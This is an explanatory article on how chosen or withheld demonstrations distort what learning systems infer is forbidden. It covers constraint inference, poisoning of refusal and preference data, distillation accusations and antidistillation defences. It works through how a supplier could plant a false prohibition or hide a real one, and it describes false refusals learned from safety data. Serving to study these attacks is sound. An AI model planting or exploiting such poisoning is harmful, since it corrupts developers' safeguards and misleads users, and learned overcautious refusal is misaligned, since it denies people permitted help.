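# How chosen or withheld demonstrations can distort what an AI learns is forbidden

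## What does it mean for a machine to learn a prohibition from examples?

Learning from demonstrations is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns its behaviour from recorded examples instead of rules that a programmer writes. Each example is a demonstration, and the person, firm or AI model that supplies it is the demonstrator. Engineers use these methods mostly to teach skills, but the same recordings can teach prohibitions. A prohibition (usually called a "constraint" in the technical literature) is a rule that a system must avoid some state, action or kind of answer, whatever reward it would bring.

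Suppose a robot carries medicines and linen around a hospital. Its makers can easily program the goal, which is to reach the right door quickly. They cannot list every rule the staff follow, because some rules depend on the time of day and others are unwritten. So they give the robot's software recordings of human couriers at work. The shortest way from the pharmacy to the laundry runs through an isolation ward, but in several hundred recorded trips every courier walks round the ward, which adds two minutes. The software contains nothing about infection, but the detours are still good reason to mark the ward as off limits.

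*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a lion. Two bridges lead to a goal, and the lion sits on the lower, quicker one. The training simulator has no lion, so an agent that only maximises its reward learns to take the lower bridge, with bad results in the real world. An expert who knows about the lion takes the longer way. An agent that also learns from the expert's detour can avoid the lower bridge without any information about lions. Anwar and colleagues think most tasks combine a goal, which is often easy to express as a reward function (a formula that scores behaviour), with things not to do, which are often hard to specify.

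### Inferring a rule from a detour

Constraint inference means working out hidden prohibitions from what demonstrators avoided even though it would have brought a higher reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure as a loop. The software plans the best route under the rules it has so far and compares that route with the demonstrators'. It adds a prohibition where its route passes through places that no demonstrator visited. It repeats these steps until its routes match the recorded ones.

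Couriers' avoidance of a place suggests a prohibition only if going there would have helped them. They avoid the boiler room too, but it leads nowhere, so their absence doesn't show that it is forbidden. To tell the ward from the boiler room, the software needs a model of what couriers would have done if no rule existed. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) calls this the nominal model. It can be generic. For example, a model of cars in general might allow speeds up to 500 km/h, so recordings from one road where nobody exceeds 100 km/h would suggest a speed limit. The nominal model can also describe the same place at an earlier time, in which case whatever the software infers is a change since then.

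In one test, software learned how people normally walk to a goal from recordings of them crossing an empty floor. Sixteen volunteers then walked to the goal with an obstacle in the way. From their paths, the software correctly inferred that something blocked the middle, but it also inferred three blocked squares where there was nothing. In a simulated grid, the same method missed a real ban on diagonal steps up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so hardly any agent would have taken such a step, and its absence from 100 demonstrations would be expected even without a ban. Nobody was trying to mislead the software in either test.

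Scobee and Sastry point out that if the software may forbid any combination of states and actions, the best-scoring answer is always to forbid everything the demonstrators did not do. That would forbid far too much, so researchers look for a small set of rules. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general aim as finding the minimum set that best explains the expert data. Researchers also allow for people's imperfect choices. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability that someone picks a route grows exponentially with the reward it earns. Under this model, slightly worse routes are common and much worse ones are rare, so one courier's detour is only weak evidence of a prohibition, but several hundred detours are strong evidence.

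Some of the newest work turns assumptions about what people would otherwise have done into training data. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses demonstrations to model how a robot moves. It then uses the model to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward than the demonstrators got, and trains on that behaviour as if it broke the rules. No real robot has to break a rule, but the invented violations are only as sound as the assumption that the demonstrators would have taken the better option if they could.

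### Copying behaviour and guessing goals

Constraint inference is related to older methods of imitation learning, the general term for training a system to behave as its demonstrators did. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, only predicts the demonstrator's action from the situation. A cloned courier robot would stay out of the ward because the couriers did, but it would have no separate rule that an engineer could inspect. It would also be fragile. Liu and colleagues note that a small prediction error can take a cloned system off the demonstrated path, and that further errors then cascade.

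Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal, in the form of a reward function, that would explain the demonstrations. But many combinations of goals and prohibitions explain the same behaviour. The couriers may walk round the ward because it is closed to them, or because the long corridor has a coffee machine. Most constraint inference avoids this problem by assuming that the reward is already known, so that only the prohibitions must be inferred. That is a strong assumption, because a demonstrator may have private reasons for a detour.

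### Refusals and preferences

Recorded behaviour is the natural way to teach prohibitions to robots and vehicles, but language models learn most of theirs from example refusals and preference data.

Developers give a model example refusals during supervised fine-tuning, when they train it to reproduce target answers to a large set of requests. Most of the requests are ordinary, but some are harmful, and the target answer to those is a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a model gives safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts when only about 5% of its training pairs are refusals. The example refusals can also come from another model instead of a person, because developers often train one model on another's outputs, a method called distillation.

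The training examples don't state a rule, so the model has to generalise from the requests that were refused, and it can pick up the wrong feature of them. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned several models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, then declined to explain how to blow up a house, but it also declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, which is a false refusal (the refusal of a harmless request). It properly answered only 39% of XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless questions worded like dangerous ones. When Kim and Kim removed the stock sentence "I'm sorry, but I cannot" from the training refusals and kept the explanation of what was wrong with the request, the figure rose to 71%, though compliance with one set of harmful requests also rose, from 2% to 6%.

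Preference data record which of two outputs a person or model judged better. Developers traditionally use them to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and then train the language model to score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, fine-tunes the language model directly on the chosen and rejected outputs. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives an example of a pair that teaches a prohibition. The developers sample several answers to one harmful prompt and, if these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, mark the refusal as chosen and the unsafe answer as rejected. Swapping the labels would teach the model to prefer the unsafe answer.

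A dataset of refusals can have a major effect on what a model learns to refuse even when it makes up very little of the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the training recipe of the open model Olmo 3, which has 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the recipe's safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the examples (roughly 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (roughly 1.5%).

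### What the methods take for granted about demonstrators

This works only if the demonstrators know the rules, obey them, and are not choosing their examples to steer the learner. Researchers usually state openly that they assume obedience. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a rule only if every demonstration respects it, so a single courier who runs through the ward in a hurry would prevent it from learning the rule against doing so. Seven years later, Zhang and colleagues still assume that demonstrators obey the constraints and do nearly as well as the constraints allow.

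Researchers give much less attention to whether examples are chosen in good faith. In an appendix on environments that involve chance, Scobee and Sastry assume that demonstrations are consistent with the constraints "by the fact that they were selected to be provided". This is sensible for a cooperative lab, but it treats selection as a guarantee of quality, even though a self-interested supplier would use selection to distort what the AI learns.

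*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "demonstration-by-expert" for the assumption that the person acts as though no learner existed. The paper proves that even a perfectly well-meaning teacher will often do better to depart from this assumption. In its navigation example, an expert heads straight for the most rewarding spot, and the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. A teacher who deliberately visits both rewarding areas gives up some reward but teaches the robot more about the whole map. Designers should therefore expect people to choose instructive examples. The model assumes that the person and the robot share a goal. If their goals differ, the teacher can use the same freedom to choose examples to mislead the robot.

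### Mistakes, skewed samples and manipulation

Demonstrations can teach the wrong lesson even when nobody means to mislead. A courier who mistakenly believes that the east lift is for surgeons only will avoid it in every recording. Similarly, the people who assembled the safety examples behind the balloon refusals wanted a safe model but got an overcautious one.

An unrepresentative sample can mislead even when every demonstration in it is correct. If all the recordings come from the night shift, when a certain corridor is locked, the robot may never use that corridor by day. The fault lies in the coverage, meaning the range of situations the data include. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that, without supplementary examples, its safety data would pair short task requests almost only with refusals. A model trained on that data alone could easily learn to refuse short requests regardless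 of their content.

It becomes manipulation when somebody causes the mistake or the skew on purpose. The recordings and the trained robot may be identical whether the cause was deliberate or accidental. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs to know the data's provenance, meaning where the data came from, who handled them and whether anyone altered them. Intent matters in practice because a person who wants a particular outcome, unlike an accidental cause such as a night-shift rota, can adapt when the developer adds a check.

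Security researchers use the term data poisoning for deliberately changing a system's training data to change what it learns. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, and it depends on whether one counts examples or tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on fine-tuned language models, gives an example in which ten poisoned pairs make up about 1% of the examples but 1.8% of the tokens.

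Official definitions of poisoning focus mainly on inserting false data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an adversary who controls part of the data "by either inserting or modifying training samples" and does not mention withholding. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that almost all the literature studies insertion or substitution, and it calls for more work on deletion. The poisoning rate is also a poor measure of deletion, because if it counts false examples, a supplier who only withholds examples has a rate of zero.

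### Adding a false rule, hiding a real one

A supplier with an interest in the outcome can distort what the system learns in two ways. One is to create a false prohibition, a rule that the system learns but that nobody with authority over the system holds. Suppose the supplier of the courier recordings deletes every trip that used the east corridor and keeps those that went the long way round. Each remaining recording is genuine, but the system learns from them that the corridor is closed.

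Omission means withholding demonstrations so that the system does not learn a real prohibition. The supplier might keep only trips whose shortest route never went near the ward. No courier in those recordings enters the ward, but none gives up a shortcut to avoid it either, so the ward looks no more forbidden than the boiler room. Deleting demonstrations can produce either result, so the two terms describe what happens to the rule, not how the supplier does it.

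| Channel | False prohibition | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | Couriers always walk round a corridor that is open to them | The trips on which couriers walked round the ward are missing |
| Example refusals | Harmless requests come with refusals | One kind of harmful request never appears with a refusal |
| Preference data | A refusal beats a good answer to a harmless request | No comparison shows a refusal beating a harmful answer |

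Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, are among the few who list withholding data as a separate attack, which they call "training data reduction". They give the example, which they do not test, of a participant in a shared legal project who holds back every document about one statute. They expect the resulting model to be ignorant of that statute, with more errors and more "I don't know" answers, and they contrast this with attacks that introduce incorrect behaviour. The contrast does not hold for prohibitions, because withholding examples of a prohibition can also lead to incorrect behaviour. A robot that has never learned that a ward is closed will go through it when that route is shorter.

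## Who would want to distort the lesson, and has anyone done it?

A demonstrator needs a motive and enough control over the examples to teach a false prohibition or hide a real one. At least five kinds of demonstrator could have both. There is little public evidence that any of them has acted on the motive, and most of that evidence concerns companies that train models on a competitor's outputs.

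### Motives and access

A company whose model a rival is copying has the most control over what the copy learns, because it produces every example the rival collects. If its model started to refuse harmless questions about tax, a copy trained on its answers might refuse those questions too, and customers might go back to the original. If the examples contained no refusals of dangerous requests, the copy might answer such requests, and its owner would face a scandal or action from regulators.

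Data vendors sell demonstrations and preference data to developers, sometimes to several competitors at once. A vendor with a stake in one developer could gain by making another's model overcautious, for instance by marking refusals as better than good answers to medical questions. Experimenters have already made a safety filter block a company's name, a result a competitor might want. A vendor could also leave out some of the refusals a client paid for, and the client might mistake the omission for carelessness.

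Developers faced this conflict of interest in June 2025, when Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a vendor that also worked for Meta's competitors. News organisations soon reported that Google and OpenAI were cutting back their work with Scale. The reported worry was that Meta would learn its rivals' plans, not that Scale would tamper with their data. Still, a vendor that knows those plans also knows which examples matter most to the client.

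Workers who record their own jobs may be training their replacements. The couriers from the hospital example could agree to avoid the east corridor during recording, and the robot would then look slower than a person. If they kept every trip near the isolation ward out of the recordings, the robot might later drive through the ward, and the hospital might withdraw it. Even without a plot, people who know they are being recorded may avoid a permitted shortcut because it looks lazy.

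Many developers also train on feedback from users, such as a thumbs up or down on an answer. One user controls very little of this data, but an organised group controls more. A group that wants an AI to avoid a subject can mark down every answer about it, and a group that wants a ban lifted can mark up answers that break it. Spammers have tried the latter approach on Gmail's spam filter. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, described at least four large attempts within a few months to skew the filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate. The spammers used false labels and didn't withhold anything, but they were trying to make the filter unlearn a real prohibition.

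A regulated firm may supply the records that software learns compliance from. For example, a haulage company's logs might be used to train an automated dispatcher. If the company leaves out every trip on which a driver stopped early because of the legal limit on driving hours, the software is unlikely to infer that there is a limit, and the company can run its lorries for longer. A large company might instead want software to learn a false prohibition. Its logs could show that it never uses some lawful practice that smaller competitors depend on, and a monitoring system trained on those logs might then flag the competitors.

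### Learning from a competitor's model

Distillation is the clearest case, because the owner of the model that supplies the examples may want the learner to fail. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says the laboratories mostly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

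DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but Anthropic's account of it is the most relevant to prohibitions. Some prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that it served as a reward model. Whoever supplies such grades influences which answers the new model learns to avoid. Other prompts asked for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects.

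If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek was collecting demonstrations of avoidance from a foreign competitor. DeepSeek has authority over its own models and wanted the rule, so the resulting prohibition would not be false. But DeepSeek would have been relying on Claude to avoid the right questions. A supplier who noticed could have distorted the rule, for instance by having Claude also steer away from harmless questions about local history.

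Distillation can also fail to pass on prohibitions. Anthropic warns, without giving measurements, that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) also say in *Antidistillation Sampling* that distilled models often fail to inherit safe behaviour. One likely reason is that a copier who asks only for code and mathematics collects few refusals, even if nobody withholds any.

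All the figures for the three campaigns come from Anthropic. It says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies, but its post includes no logs that an outsider could check. Anthropic also has an interest in making these claims, because it competes with the three laboratories and argues in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for US export controls on chips. None of the three had replied publicly when the technology news site TechInformed published its report. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits. Many commentators had little sympathy because Anthropic had faced complaints about how it gathered its own training data.

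The US government and OpenAI have since made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on an April memo on the subject from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quoted Kratsios saying in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. A day later, Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence.

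In September Anthropic published a second account, in a wider report on misuse. According to the US broadcaster WDEZ, the account covered seven China-based laboratories and called a campaign linked to Alibaba the largest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

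The fullest reply to the claims about Kimi K3 has come from China's commerce ministry, in a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The spokesperson said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies have distilled Chinese models, but offered no evidence for the second point. The German broadcaster DW quoted Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, who credited much of Kimi's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. Neaher may well be right even if Moonshot did use Claude's outputs.

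### Making outputs that teach badly

In its February post, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make its outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. Researchers call this antidistillation. The provider alters its model's outputs so that people can still use them but another model learns badly from them. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) treat it as a kind of data poisoning in which the victim gets no clean examples from the provider. In most poisoning attacks, the attacker controls only a small share of the data.

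Savani and colleagues' method, antidistillation sampling, changes the odds with which a model picks each token. They call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the copy the student. The provider can't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small stand-in, called the proxy. For each possible next token, the method estimates whether training on that token would make the proxy worse at some task, such as school mathematics. It then makes the harmful tokens more likely:

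probability of a token ∝ exp[ log p(teacher) / τ + λΔ ]

In this formula, p(teacher) is the probability the teacher normally assigns to the token, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Δ is the estimated increase in the proxy's error after a small training step on that token. The provider sets λ according to how much it wants to harm the student, and if λ is zero, the teacher generates text as usual.

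Working out Δ directly would require a training step and a long test for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues take a shortcut. They keep a second copy of the proxy whose settings they have nudged a small distance, ε, in the direction that makes it worse at the task. If the worsened copy finds a token more likely than the original proxy does, then training on that token would push a model in the harmful direction:

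Δ ≈ [ log p(worsened proxy) − log p(proxy) ] / ε

In their experiment, the teacher could stay 70% accurate while its outputs made the student less accurate than it was before distillation. The student's architecture differed from the proxy's, so the harm carried over to a model the provider hadn't planned for. Making the teacher more random did the same damage only after the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, put the student's loss at roughly 40% when the teacher's is 20%. Honest customers also get the worse outputs, unless the provider can tell them apart from copiers.

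The outputs can also look damaged. Savani and colleagues print one answer to an arithmetic problem about a painter's sales, from a setting at which the teacher scores about 71%. The answer begins with stray words, including "fiber" several times, followed by an apology for not being designed to help with "painting charges or sales calculations", and then a correct solution. The apology is a false refusal, which a student could in principle learn from, but it seems to be an accident.

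### Cheaper methods, and ways round them

Researchers have since looked for changes that harm the teacher's performance less and are harder to spot. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second language model rewrite the teacher's reasoning while keeping the answer correct. This reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher performed as well as before or better. Stronger students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they were better at learning the corrupted reasoning.

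Hartman and colleagues delete sentences instead. Earlier research had found that a few sentences in a model's reasoning, such as plans and second thoughts, strongly influence what follows. The method finds these sentences by measuring how much attention they receive from later parts of the reasoning. It then removes some of them and leaves the final answer unchanged. The students learned less well, although the teacher had written every sentence they trained on. Of all the antidistillation methods, this is the most like omission, though it withholds a way of reasoning rather than a rule.

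The least demanding approach changes only the style of the teacher's answers. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, published in November 2026, Ngo and Chattopadhyay adjust the teacher's internal activity so that it rambles, follows a dead end before correcting itself, or uses heavy jargon. They need no proxy, and they alter answers only for users whom a detector has flagged as copiers. Mixing four styles cut most students' accuracy on mathematics problems by roughly 6% to 12%. The effect was pronounced only when at least 75% of the training answers had an altered style, and at 50% or below the students did about as well as without the defence. A detector that misses half the copying would therefore give almost no protection. A copier can also clean the answers by rewriting them in a plain style. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay had a 14-billion-parameter model do this, students could learn easily from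 the results, and they learned better from rewritten answers that had started in some of the other styles than from those that had started in the least wordy one.

Libon and colleagues show with antidistillation sampling that whether a defence works depends on what the copier can do. They describe a copier by how many queries it can make, how many different questions it has, and which features of the interface it uses. The original test assumed one query per question and no cleaning of the answers. Deleting repeated passages alone raised the student above its undistilled accuracy at every setting where the teacher kept at least 70%. At the three weakest settings, doubling the queries restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Letting the copier supply the first word of each answer helped further, and with enough queries it almost cancelled the defence at all the settings they tried.

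Libon and colleagues also point out that honest customers will ask again when they get a wrong answer. At the stronger settings, a copier can recover almost everything by repeating questions only as often as those customers would. A provider can't easily prevent this, because limiting repeated questions would also hurt the customers the defence has already inconvenienced.

These methods make the student less capable without teaching it that anything is forbidden. The experiments measure how many mathematics or other reasoning questions the student gets right. Savani and colleagues say that a provider could target almost any student capability, so somebody might adapt the idea to refusals. That might not work well against an alert copier, who would probably throw out refusals as useless for teaching mathematics or code, but would then also lose the examples of real prohibitions.

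### The "fake tools" in Claude Code

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. A routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the release contained "some internal source code".

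These reports show that the leak was real, but the claim that the code contained a defence against copying comes from a programmer who blogs as alex000kim. Claude can use tools, such as a file search, which are defined in hidden instructions at the start of a session. The blogger found a setting called "fake_tools", which instructed Anthropic's server to add definitions of tools that don't exist. Anyone who recorded the traffic to train a competing model would also record the fake definitions.

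The setting worked only in some versions and types of session, and only if Anthropic had also switched it on remotely. The leaked code was for the program on the user's computer, and it shows that Anthropic had built a way to request fake tools from the server. The server added the fakes, so the leak does not show what they looked like, how often it added them or whether any competitor trained on them. The blogger thought anyone serious about copying could get around the measure in about an hour.

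Libon and colleagues, who cite this blog post, list the fake tools among defences that providers have deployed. They also list a second feature from the leak, which replaces some of Claude's reasoning with summaries. The blog post is weaker support for listing the second feature, since it describes that feature as limited to Anthropic's own staff. Even if the fake tools reached every copier, they would most likely teach a model the fault of calling tools that don't exist, rather than teach it that something is forbidden.

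There is firmer evidence that Anthropic has planned to give some users worse help without an obvious sign. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's description of a measure in Claude Fable 5 that limited the model's effectiveness at developing frontier language models. The measure could modify the user's prompt or adjust the model itself. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and people across the AI community objected when they learned of it. The measure concerned what users could build with Claude's help, so it was not strictly antidistillation, but the motive was similar if Anthropic meant to hold back competitors.

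### Documented, alleged and possible

The best-documented attempt to remove a prohibition through training data is the spammers' campaign against Gmail, which used false reports rather than selected demonstrations. Anthropic has also said it wants to make its outputs less useful to copiers. The distillation campaigns, including DeepSeek's supposed collection of evasive answers, remain allegations. The public record does not show a developer whose model was copied, a data vendor, a group of workers or a regulated firm choosing demonstrations to plant a false prohibition or hide a real one. The evidence about them is indirect and consists of a plausible motive, access to the data and experiments on related attacks. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, since a deliberate gap in training data can look just like an accidental one.

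## How can chosen demonstrations create a rule that does not exist?

Scobee and Sastry's version of constraint inference shows most clearly how a choice of genuine recordings can create a false prohibition, because it decides what to forbid using a number that a reader can calculate by hand. The method's strictness helps the developer, since one honest recording can stop a false rule. Several later methods are less strict and lose some of that protection. No published study appears to have tried the attack on any of these methods, so the evidence is indirect and comes from their mathematics and their mistakes with honest data.

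### How the software picks a rule

Scobee and Sastry's software begins with the nominal model, which contains the places, the possible moves and the reward, but none of the hidden rules. It gives every possible path a probability:

probability of a path = exp(reward of the path) / Z

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the paths the rules allow, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path that earns one point more than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. The full formula also has a factor for how reliably people choose the better path, but Scobee and Sastry include it in the reward.

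Suppose the software now adds a rule that forbids some of the paths. Their probability drops to zero and the remaining paths become more likely. The software searches for the rule that makes the recorded trips most probable. The probability of a set of recordings is the product of the probabilities of the individual trips, so a rule that forbids even one recorded trip makes the product zero. Among the rules that forbid no recorded trip, the best is the one that removes the most probability, which means it forbids something people would be expected to do often but never did in the recordings.

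Each candidate rule forbids one place, action or feature (a labelled property such as a wet floor). For each candidate, the software estimates the share of expected paths that would break it at least once. It adds the candidate with the largest share among those that no demonstration breaks, recalculates the probabilities with the new rule in force, and repeats the process.

The software adds one rule at a time because finding the best combination is computationally hard. Scobee and Sastry prove that two rules chosen this way remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and that the guarantee never falls below about 63%, however many rules the software adds. This guarantee covers only how well the rules explain the recordings, so if somebody has skewed the recordings, a better search would only find rules that explain the skewed data better.

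### When it stops

Adding another rule nearly always improves the fit a little, so the software needs a stopping condition. Scobee and Sastry compare the mix of trips the model predicts with the mix in the recordings, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The software stops adding rules when the next one would reduce the divergence by no more than a set threshold.

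The size of that reduction, or gain, follows from the formula for a path's probability. Let m be the share of the current probability that a new rule removes. The surviving paths had a combined probability of 1 − m and must now add up to 1, so the software divides the probability of each by 1 − m. The divergence is an average, over the recorded trips, of the logarithm of recorded frequency divided by predicted probability. The recorded frequencies stay the same while every predicted probability rises by the same factor, so the divergence falls by

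gain = −ln(1 − m)

Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 for their main results. The gain exceeds 0.1 when m exceeds 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%, so the software forbids something only if it expected more than 9.5% of trips to include it and no recorded trip did.

The formula does not include the number of demonstrations, so several hundred detours produce exactly the same gain as one, even though they are much better evidence of a rule. Scobee and Sastry wanted this, because a test based on the probability of the recordings would have depended on how many there were. The formula also leaves out the reward of the recorded trips, so it makes no difference whether the couriers took a slightly longer way or an absurdly long one. A supplier can therefore get as large a gain from a few odd trips as from many plausible ones.

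### A worked example with three routes

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from Scobee and Sastry's paper. A hospital courier can get from the pharmacy to the outpatient building through the loading dock, along a corridor or round the ring road. The rewards are −2, −3 and −5 respectively, and mostly reflect the time each route takes. All three routes are open to everyone. The supplier provides only demonstrations of trips along the corridor.

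| Route | Reward | Probability with no rules | After a ban on the dock | After a second ban, on the ring road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading dock | −2 | 70.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Corridor | −3 | 25.9% | 88.1% | 100% |
| Ring road | −5 | 3.5% | 11.9% | 0% |

The software predicts that about 70.5% of trips will go through the dock, but none of the demonstrated trips do. The gain from forbidding the dock is −ln(1 − 0.705), or about 1.22, which is twelve times the threshold. Once the dock is forbidden, the ring road's expected share rises from 3.5% to 11.9%. The gain from forbidding the ring road is then 0.127, just over the threshold, so the software forbids it too.

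The supplier may never have intended the ban on the ring road. At the start, that ban would have brought a gain of only 0.036, and the software would not have added it. After banning the dock, the software predicted that more people would use the ring road, which made the road look suspicious. The robot now has only one permitted route, the corridor, and can't make the delivery if a spill blocks it.

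A false prohibition can also spread to the places around it. Scobee and Sastry's software forbids any place whose every exit leads to something forbidden, on the assumption that nobody would knowingly enter it. If the only way off a one-way ramp is through the dock, the ramp becomes off limits too. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), constraint learning in general recovers the forbidden area together with every state from which entering that area is inevitable. For a heavy robot, this would include approaching the dock too fast to stop.

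### One honest trip

If the recordings also include a single courier trip through the dock, the software can't adopt a ban on the dock, because that ban would make the recorded trip impossible. This holds whether the supplier has provided ten corridor trips or ten thousand. The ring road keeps its original 3.5% and also stays open, so the one dock trip prevents both false prohibitions.

To plant a false rule under this method, a supplier therefore has to control every demonstration that bears on the rule, which can be a small share of the dataset. A recording of a trip from the kitchen to the wards, which would never pass the dock anyway, gives no evidence that the dock is allowed. If only 40 of a hospital's 2,000 recordings run from the pharmacy to the outpatient building, a vendor who supplies those 40 controls 2% of the data and can still make the AI learn that the dock is forbidden. Developers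 often divide recording work by site, shift or task, and any of these divisions could leave one supplier with all the recordings for some routes.

A few honest trips may also all miss the route by chance. If people normally take a route with probability m, the chance that n honest trips all avoid it is (1 − m) to the power n. Three honest trips would all miss the dock only about 2.6% of the time. But if people take some other route on 12% of trips, which is enough to pass the threshold, ten honest trips would all miss it about 28% of the time. So when other people also contribute data, the easiest target is something useful that people do only occasionally.

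### The same mistake with honest data

Scobee and Sastry's tests show when the software invents rules, though none of the tests included an attack. Their simulated 9-by-9 grid had forbidden features, actions and squares. With 100 demonstrations and the threshold at 0.1, the software found constraints of all three kinds, and those it added matched real ones.

They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, and repeated each setting with ten fresh draws. A larger share of the learned rules were false when the threshold was low or there were few demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the software's predictions could match the recordings very closely even though many of its rules were false. A developer who checks only how well the learned rules explain the data would miss these false rules.

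More demonstrations helped because they make an accidental gap less likely. Suppose people include a permitted action in 9.5% of their trips, right at the threshold. The chance that every trip lacks the action is about 37% for ten unselected trips, less than 1% for fifty, and about 1 in 22,000 for a hundred. This protection depends on nobody having picked the trips. A supplier can choose a hundred that all lack the action, and the software will treat the gap as it would an accidental one.

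The trial with 16 volunteers had the same difficulty at a fixed setting. The software marked only some squares of the real obstacle, and it also marked three obstacles that did not exist. Scobee and Sastry say that marking the rest of the real obstacle would have required a lower threshold, which could have added more spurious squares. Raising the threshold makes false rules harder to plant, but it also makes the software miss more real ones.

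Using demonstrators with different tastes helps only partly. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* applies the same step-by-step search to recordings from several kinds of expert. In one test, ten trips came from a simulated expert who liked walking on grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and both had to stay out of the water. The software correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited. Over 50 repetitions, it found about 95% of the forbidden tiles on average, but about 13% of the tiles it marked were allowed.

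According to the paper, such mistakes are likely on the best paths, where an unvisited tile produces a very large gain, while one in a far corner produces almost none. A supplier can therefore most easily plant a false prohibition on the route that everyone would otherwise take, where it also does the most harm. Honest contributors are most likely to use that route, so the attack works best without them.

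Much of the field relies on demonstrations that cover the environment well. Liu and colleagues list 18 sets of methods, and they class 12 as suited to full coverage and six as suited to partial coverage. Even those six may work poorly against a hostile supplier, who can leave the gap where it will mislead most.

### Methods that forgive violations

Scobee and Sastry regarded their method's strictness as a drawback, because one careless courier can keep it from learning a real rule, and they hoped for methods that could learn rules people usually respect. But a method that tolerates an occasional breach of a real rule may also discount the honest trip that would have disproved a false one. In both cases, the recordings show most people avoiding the dock and one person going through it.

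Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of rules with a neural network that gives each combination of situation and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training raises the scores of what the demonstrators did and lowers the scores of what the software's own reward-seeking agent does. A further term pushes all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. They intend the network to represent absolute prohibitions, but a single honest demonstration of an action no longer rules out a prohibition on it, because each demonstration is only one term in an average.

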